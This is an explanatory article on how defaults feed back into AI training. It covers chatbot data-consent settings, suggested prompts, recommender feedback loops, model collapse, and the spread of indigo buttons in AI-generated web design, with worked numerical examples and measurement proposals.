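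Anthropic was the last of these companies to change. Before autumn 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly allowed it, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Since then, the setting has been on unless the user turns it off. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On", according to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). They could put off the decision, at first until 28 September. Anthropic's announcement now gives the deadline as 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

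Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both are fair. Everyone had to respond, which should reduce the inattention that keeps many defaults in place, but anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading the window agreed to training.

| Service | Training setting | How a user can stay out | What complicates staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
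| ChatGPT, personal plans | On | Switch off data sharing | Rating a reply can make the whole conversation available |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Preset to on | Switch it off, or delete the chat | Anthropic may still use flagged chats and feedback |
| Gemini | On | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Gemini then generally stops saving chats |
| Grok and DeepSeek | On | Opt out | Varies by company |
| Meta AI, Copilot and Amazon's Nova | On | Not all three offer an opt-out | Companies may add data from their other products |
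| ChatGPT business plans | Off | No action needed | |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education, and the API | Outside the consumer policy | No action needed | |

These settings determine which buttons can affect a later model. If a shop builds its own assistant on Claude through the API and adds a dinner button, the consumer policy does not put its customers' clicks into Anthropic's training data. The same button in Claude's free consumer app can affect training, because the chats of people who leave the training setting on are eligible.

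The settings also determine whose needs the data represent. Chats on business subscriptions are largely missing, but four of the six companies in the study by King and colleagues appeared to include children's chats. Anthropic's update covers only new and resumed chats. Google's arrangement probably discourages people with long-running projects from opting out, because they lose the most if Gemini stops saving their chats. Most of the data from people who opt out comes from chats they rated or safety systems flagged, which aren't typical of their requests.

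Opt-outs could shift the mix of topics in the training data more than a button does. Suppose 1 per cent of all prompts concern leases, and people who ask about them are wary because they are in a dispute. If 40 per cent of lease questions come from people who have opted out, compared with 10 per cent of other prompts, the lease share of the training data is 0.6/(0.6 + 89.1), or about 0.67 per cent. The dinner button in the earlier example lowered it only to 0.95 per cent. The share would stay at 1 per cent if people opted out at the same rate whatever they asked about. These rates are invented, and real ones could be much closer together.

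### How many people change the setting

No company appears to publish the share of users who have turned training off. Christakis calls the evidence on users' expectations thin and cites a British study in which 76 per cent of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. That suggests many people have never considered the setting, but the figure doesn't measure whether they changed it.

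Results from other defaults are at best a rough guide to how many people will let their chats be used for training. Most new employees stayed in pension plans that enrolled them automatically, but a pension benefits the employee. Training on chats mainly benefits the company, so more people might opt out if they noticed the setting.

The overall opt-out rate would limit how far consent can distort the training data, no matter who opts out. If 10 per cent of all prompts came from people who had opted out, a topic with half of all prompts would have between 44 and 56 per cent of the training data. A topic with a 1 per cent share could fall to zero or rise to 1.1 per cent. Rare requests are the most exposed because a small group of cautious users can remove one entirely by opting out.

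### What companies disclose

Companies disclose more about their consent rules than about what they do with the chats afterwards. Even the consent rules are scattered; King and colleagues found at least six separate OpenAI policies governing chat data. They conclude that companies' policies often lack essential information about their practices. A Stanford (2025) summary of the study adds that users should worry about sensitive information they share with a chatbot, even in an uploaded file.

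A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers to publish information about their training data. King and colleagues expect it to have little effect because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

Outsiders don't know how many consumer chats enter a given model's training, which topics they cover or how much weight they carry relative to other data. They also don't know which deduplication rules companies now apply to their own logs. The 2022 InstructGPT paper gave dataset sizes and a per-user cap, but more recent work by Naous, Karvonen and their colleagues describes how public collections are cleaned.

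The most useful missing number about example prompts is the share of training conversations that began with a click on a suggestion, before and after deduplication. Companies could collect it easily, since SiteGPT already tags such conversations for the websites that use its chatbots. A developer that kept the tag through data cleaning could also count how many requests a button supplied to each new model.

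## When the loop amplifies a nudge and when it fades

After cleaning the logs, a developer can use them to choose the next suggestions as well as to train the next model. The rule it follows largely determines how long a nudge lasts. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

A chatbot's opening screen has room for one suggested prompt. Without any suggestion, 5 per cent of requests would be for dinner plans, so 5 per cent is the topic's natural demand. One user in ten takes whatever the screen suggests, and the other nine ask for what they wanted anyway. If the developer features dinner plans, their share of the log is 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 per cent. In general,

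logged share = (1 − a) × d + a × s

where d is natural demand, a is the share of users who take the suggestion, and s is the share of screens that show the topic.

Suppose software now draws each suggestion at random in proportion to the log, so that s is the previous round's logged share. The next share is 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.145, or 5.95 per cent, followed by 5.1 per cent and then about 5 again. Subtracting d from both sides of the formula shows that the gap between logged share and natural demand is multiplied by a each round, so nine-tenths of it disappears each time.

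If the most-logged topic always gets the slot, s is 1 in every round and its share stays at 14.5 per cent. Another topic could replace it only if that topic's natural demand were above 16.1 per cent, because the logged share of a topic that isn't featured is only nine-tenths of its natural demand.

Habits can also change demand. Suppose that a fifth of the gap between logged share and natural demand becomes new demand each round. While dinner plans hold the slot, the gap is a × (1 − d), so

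new d = d + 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − d)

The share of requests that would naturally be for something other than dinner plans starts at 95 per cent and shrinks by a fiftieth of its value each round. After n rounds it is 0.95 × 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at n = 32, when most people would ask for dinner plans without any suggestion.

| Logged share after | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
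| Suggestions in proportion to the log | 14.5% | 5.95% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| The same, with new habits | 14.5% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Top topic always suggested | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| The same, with new habits | 14.5% | 16.2% | 17.9% | 30.1% | 55.2% |

In the second row the nudge mostly fades, but a single featured round leaves demand about two points higher for good.

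Many products will use a rule between these two, such as a ranking that favours popular topics without giving them every screen. If people form no new habits, a small gap grows only when each extra point of a topic's logged share raises its screen share by more than 1/a points, which is ten points here. The fewer people follow suggestions, the more sharply screen share has to rise with logged share for the gap to grow. The example also assumes that every suggestion is equally tempting, but in Sun's search-bar experiment trending words worked and niche ones hardly did, so popular topics probably have an advantage that the formula leaves out.

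### Recommenders that learn from clicks

Recommender systems, which choose videos, news or products for each user, have run loops like this for much longer than chatbots. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a user whose interests change with what the system shows her. It calls the loop degenerate if her interests end up arbitrarily far from where they began, and proves that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing her the same item. The conditions are roughly that her interest always has a chance of rising further when it is above some level, and of falling further when it is below that level.

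They then simulated systems that each showed one user five items at a time. For about half of the items, a click raised her interest slightly and ignoring the item lowered it. For the others, the effect ran the other way. Every system except one that chose at random soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced her interest most. A system that knew her interests exactly and always showed her favourites narrowed faster than systems that had to learn from her clicks and tried less familiar items.

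Random exploration slowed the narrowing in some cases, but could also speed it up by uncovering the most reinforcing items sooner. Jiang and colleagues favour a steady supply of new items, so that the system never has to show any item indefinitely. A chatbot developer could do this with little effort by replacing its example prompts on a schedule, regardless of their click rates.

The simulated user is an extreme version of the table's last row because she had no outside needs to pull her back. Evidence from real recommenders is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that the range of films recommended and chosen narrowed over time. They also cite a Facebook study in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm. Qiu and colleagues point out that systematic reviews of online echo chambers have not settled the matter either. They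 add that recommenders adapt to each person, whereas language models mostly learn from all users together, so any narrowing would affect the whole group.

### Models that label their own data

A model can also pick its answers either by sampling them in proportion to their probability or by always taking the most likely one. Taori and Hashimoto tested their limit on accumulated bias by running the loop on three kinds of data, and the results varied widely.

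In the first experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing.

The second experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were women. The first model labelled 90 per cent of them as women. With an error of 20 points and four model labels for every human one, the limit on the shift is five times 20, or 100 points, which excludes no possible result. The share labelled as women reached 97 per cent within 16 rounds. It reached 95 per cent even when people supplied half of the new labels, so a large supply of human data helped little when the model exaggerated the pattern from the start. For activities dominated by men, the labels shifted towards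 men.

The third experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to finish sentences, and counted the quotation marks in the results as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked words more or less at random from its own probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was above the predicted limit. The limit failed because the search method does not guarantee a small error per round. The share of toxic text stayed at 14.5 per cent with random picking and fell to 11.5 per cent with the search, further from the 23 per cent in the dataset.

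In all three experiments, the inputs came from a fixed source. Taori and Hashimoto justify this by noting that a photo-tagging model is unlikely to change which photographs people take. But example prompts are meant to change what people ask, so the experiments are better evidence about a chatbot's replies than about its users' requests.

### Model collapse and real data

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and quality in models trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that rare cases disappear first. If a topic appears on average once in each training set, the chance that it is missing in any one round is about 37 per cent, and a model that learns only from that set can't bring it back. If this continues, only one topic eventually remains, and each topic's chance of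 being that one equals its original share.

This kind of random sampling error matters for rare requests but affects common ones very slowly. The chance that two random conversations concern different topics falls by a factor of 1 − 1/M per round, where M is the size of the training set. With a million conversations, halving that chance would take about 690,000 rounds. Faster collapse requires another source of error, such as a model that overproduces common topics.

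Shumailov and colleagues saw much faster losses in an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was probably faster because the team generated text by searching for probable wording, the method that proved unstable for Taori and Hashimoto. When the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every round, performance dropped only slightly.

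Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that replacing the old data each round is unrealistic because developers usually add to it. They trained small language models on children's stories under both policies. Test error rose when each generation's text replaced the previous data, and stayed level or fell when the new text was added to the original stories.

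They also studied simple linear models, where the mathematics is tractable. If the data are replaced, each round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, round i makes up only about 1/i of the pool, and its contribution to squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If a developer discards the original data but generates ever larger datasets, error grows logarithmically, which is slower than with replacement but faster than with accumulation.

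| Relative error after | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Replace with a growing generated set | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Keep everything and add | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Keeping the original data did not prevent every loss. In an experiment on images of faces, models trained on accumulated data still distinguished men from women but stopped producing details such as glasses. Their error also rose slowly, whereas error had not risen for text.

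More recent work mostly supports keeping real data but is more cautious about how much is needed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a high enough ratio of real data as critical and warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In their mathematics, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, while other researchers also count a loss that levels off. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the likely harm is narrow models that handle frequent patterns well and rare ones badly, rather than models that produce gibberish. It predicts that speakers of languages with little online text will lose most.

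In chat logs, it is unclear what counts as real data. A person sends a clicked example prompt, but the developer wrote the words and perhaps supplied the idea. If a log consists largely of clicks, adding more logs like it brings in little outside information. The questions people ask without a suggestion are the useful part. Keeping old data also preserves old distortions, which explains Hardt's finding that ever-growing pools recover so slowly.

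### The indigo button

The best-known story of a small default spreading through AI training is about the colour indigo. Tailwind UI is a set of ready-made buttons, menus and page sections built with Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. In August 2025 Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, posted an apology for making every Tailwind UI button indigo five years earlier, which he said had led to "every AI generated UI on earth also being indigo", as quoted in GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend*. Zuo describes the post as a joke in *An Accidental Choice, a Butterfly Effect, and the Future of AI Aesthetics*.

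West's *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* gives the usual explanation. Developers copied the components without changing the colour, tutorials and public code filled up with indigo, and language models learned that web buttons are indigo. AI tools then published more purple sites, which became training data for the next models. West offers no measurements for any of these steps.

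There is good evidence for the beginning and end of this chain, since the person who set the default has described it publicly and AI companies confirm the habit. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) says that a model asked for a landing page without guidance will "almost always" use the Inter font and purple gradients on white. It attributes this to safe design choices that dominate the web pages in training data, and does not mention Tailwind.

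The link between them is an inference, though a plausible one. Nobody appears to have published the share of indigo buttons in any model's training data, or trained a model without Tailwind UI code to see whether the purple disappeared. There are also other explanations:

- Zuo thinks purple caught on because people associate it with technology and mystery.
- YouWare's *How We Escaped the Purple Prison of AI Frontends*, by a company that sells AI website building, recounts that Claude Sonnet kept producing purple pages however detailed the instructions, and that the problem ended when the company switched to OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex. If both models learned from much the same public code, something else in their training must matter too.
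- In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), researchers examined 120 personal websites that AI models had made for users of different ages and sexes. Purple appeared on ten sites for young women, four for older women and none for men. A single learned default would not vary like that.

The claim that AI-made pages made later models more likely to produce purple pages is weaker still. Models were already producing purple pages by mid-2025, and copying from human developers is enough to explain that. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language web pages in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in the text of 10 per cent. Suppose that AI also designed a tenth of new pages, that all of those had indigo buttons, and that 5 per cent of the other pages did. Indigo's share would then be 14.5 per cent, as in the dinner example. If models choose colours in proportion to what they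 have seen, indigo fades. If they always choose the most common colour, indigo persists only as long as it is the most common, and it grows only if AI makes more of the web or people start to prefer it.

Purple may be losing ground because people noticed it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a loop self-negating when people's reaction to a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. Similarly, developers came to see purple as a mark of AI design and told models to avoid it. OpenAI's *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* includes the instruction "No purple bias or dark mode bias".

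These corrections can create a new favourite. OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions* also restrict beige and cream, dark blue, and brown and orange colour schemes. *WebViSE* (2026) warns against using beige or cream merely to replace an unrequested dark design. Anthropic's design instructions for Claude, in a copy hosted by MCP Directory, ban purple gradients and overused fonts such as Inter, then warn against converging on Space Grotesk too. We would expect this if a model tends to take its top choice, because removing that choice moves the next one to the top.

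### What models choose when nobody specifies

These unprompted choices are concentrated, both across models and within each one. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 leading models 160 design briefs each and scored how different the resulting pages were, from 0 for identical to 1. Designs by different companies' models for the same brief scored 0.592 on average, while a human design compared with a model's scored 0.764. Each model also received pairs of briefs with the same goal but a different kind of product. Its two designs scored 0.581, compared with 0.902 for human designers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed most from its rivals but varied its own designs least, so a model that stands out from others doesn't necessarily produce varied work. The models nearly always met the briefs' requirements.

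The pattern is milder on published sites. In *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, Krebs checked 1,590 pages from Show HN, a section of the technology forum Hacker News where people post their own projects. He looked for 16 features that designers associate with AI, and 22 per cent of the pages had at least four. In a detailed count of about 500 sites, he found an indigo or violet accent colour on 10.7 per cent, gradients on 28 per cent, and the unmodified style of shadcn/ui, a free set of interface components, on 23.5 per cent. He did not score pages from before AI tools existed, so the counts don't show how much has changed. He remarks that sites looked alike then too, because everyone used another toolkit, Bootstrap.

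Software choices are easier to count than styles. In February 2026, Ong and Vikati sent Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication" (*What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, 2026). They later repeated the test on Claude Fable 5, a newer model with more recent training data (Amplifying, *What Fable Actually Chooses*).

| Share of picks in its category | Three models, February 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
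|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated testing and release) | 94% | 100% |
| Stripe (payments) | 91% | 100% |
| shadcn/ui (interface components) | 90% | 52% |
| Tailwind CSS (styling) | 68% | 63% |
| Zustand (managing an app's data) | 65% | 47% |
| Code written from scratch, all categories | 12% | 21% |

Some leaders rose to 100 per cent, others fell, and six of the 19 categories compared had a new winner, whereas a simple runaway loop would push every leader up. The samples for Fable are small, with only 21 picks for interface components. Fable chose shadcn/ui all 11 times in one type of project and a rival, Mantine, all 10 times in another, so shadcn/ui's overall share fell even though Fable's choice was consistent within each type of project.

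The tests also suggest that models don't simply copy whatever is common in their training data. Redux, a long-established tool for managing an app's data, got none of the 88 picks in its category in February despite its market position. Fable and the related model Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month, picked the same tool in only 80 per cent of the cases compared. But Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a tool's quality from that of its frequency in the training data.

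AI developers' own example prompts may also contribute. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, in a copy on PromptHub, includes a sample prompt that lists Tailwind as the default for styling. A programmer who pastes in that prompt is asking for Tailwind, and any later count of what GPT-5 builds with will include the result.

### Measurements that would identify the regime

A chatbot developer could find out which row of the dinner example's table describes its product by permanently keeping the empty-box group from the test proposed earlier. That group's requests show natural demand in every round, including the effects of outside changes such as exam season. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish these outside changes from those that a model causes, and a developer can't separate the two using a log alone. Subtracting the group's share from everyone else's gives the gap.

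Suppose the gap is 9.5 points while dinner plans are featured. If it is about 1 point after the developer lets the log choose the next suggestions, the ratio is 0.1 and the nudge is fading. A ratio that stays at 1 means the topic has locked in the slot, and a ratio above 1 means the loop is amplifying the nudge. Three further measurements would show why:

- The share of people who follow a suggestion gives a. It needs a separate estimate for each topic, because people follow suggestions for popular topics more often.
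- The record of which suggestions appeared, set against the log from the round before, gives the steepness of the ranking. The danger point is a slope of 1/a.
- The users whose examples the developer removes partway through the same test show how much demand the suggestions created. If 7 per cent of their requests are for dinner plans, compared with 5 per cent in the empty-box group, two points have become habit.

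A developer could test whether retraining adds anything by repeating the first measurement after each new model, keeping the suggestions the same, and checking whether the gap changed.

For coding models, outsiders can do part of this by sending the same unprompted requests to every new release, as Amplifying has begun to do, and reporting results separately for each type of project. But they can't see the training data, so when a model chooses a tool 90 per cent of the time, they can't tell whether the tool's share of that data was 90 per cent or 30 per cent. A laboratory could test whether models amplify a default by planting one. It could train copies of a small model on web pages in which, say, 5, 20 and 60 per cent of the buttons were orange, then count the orange buttons each copy produced. Shares close to 5, 20 and 60 per cent would mean that the model reproduces what it saw, so its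 output would not add to the bias. If the share jumped from almost none to almost all once orange was the most common colour, one early default could decide the button colour on nearly every page the model makes.
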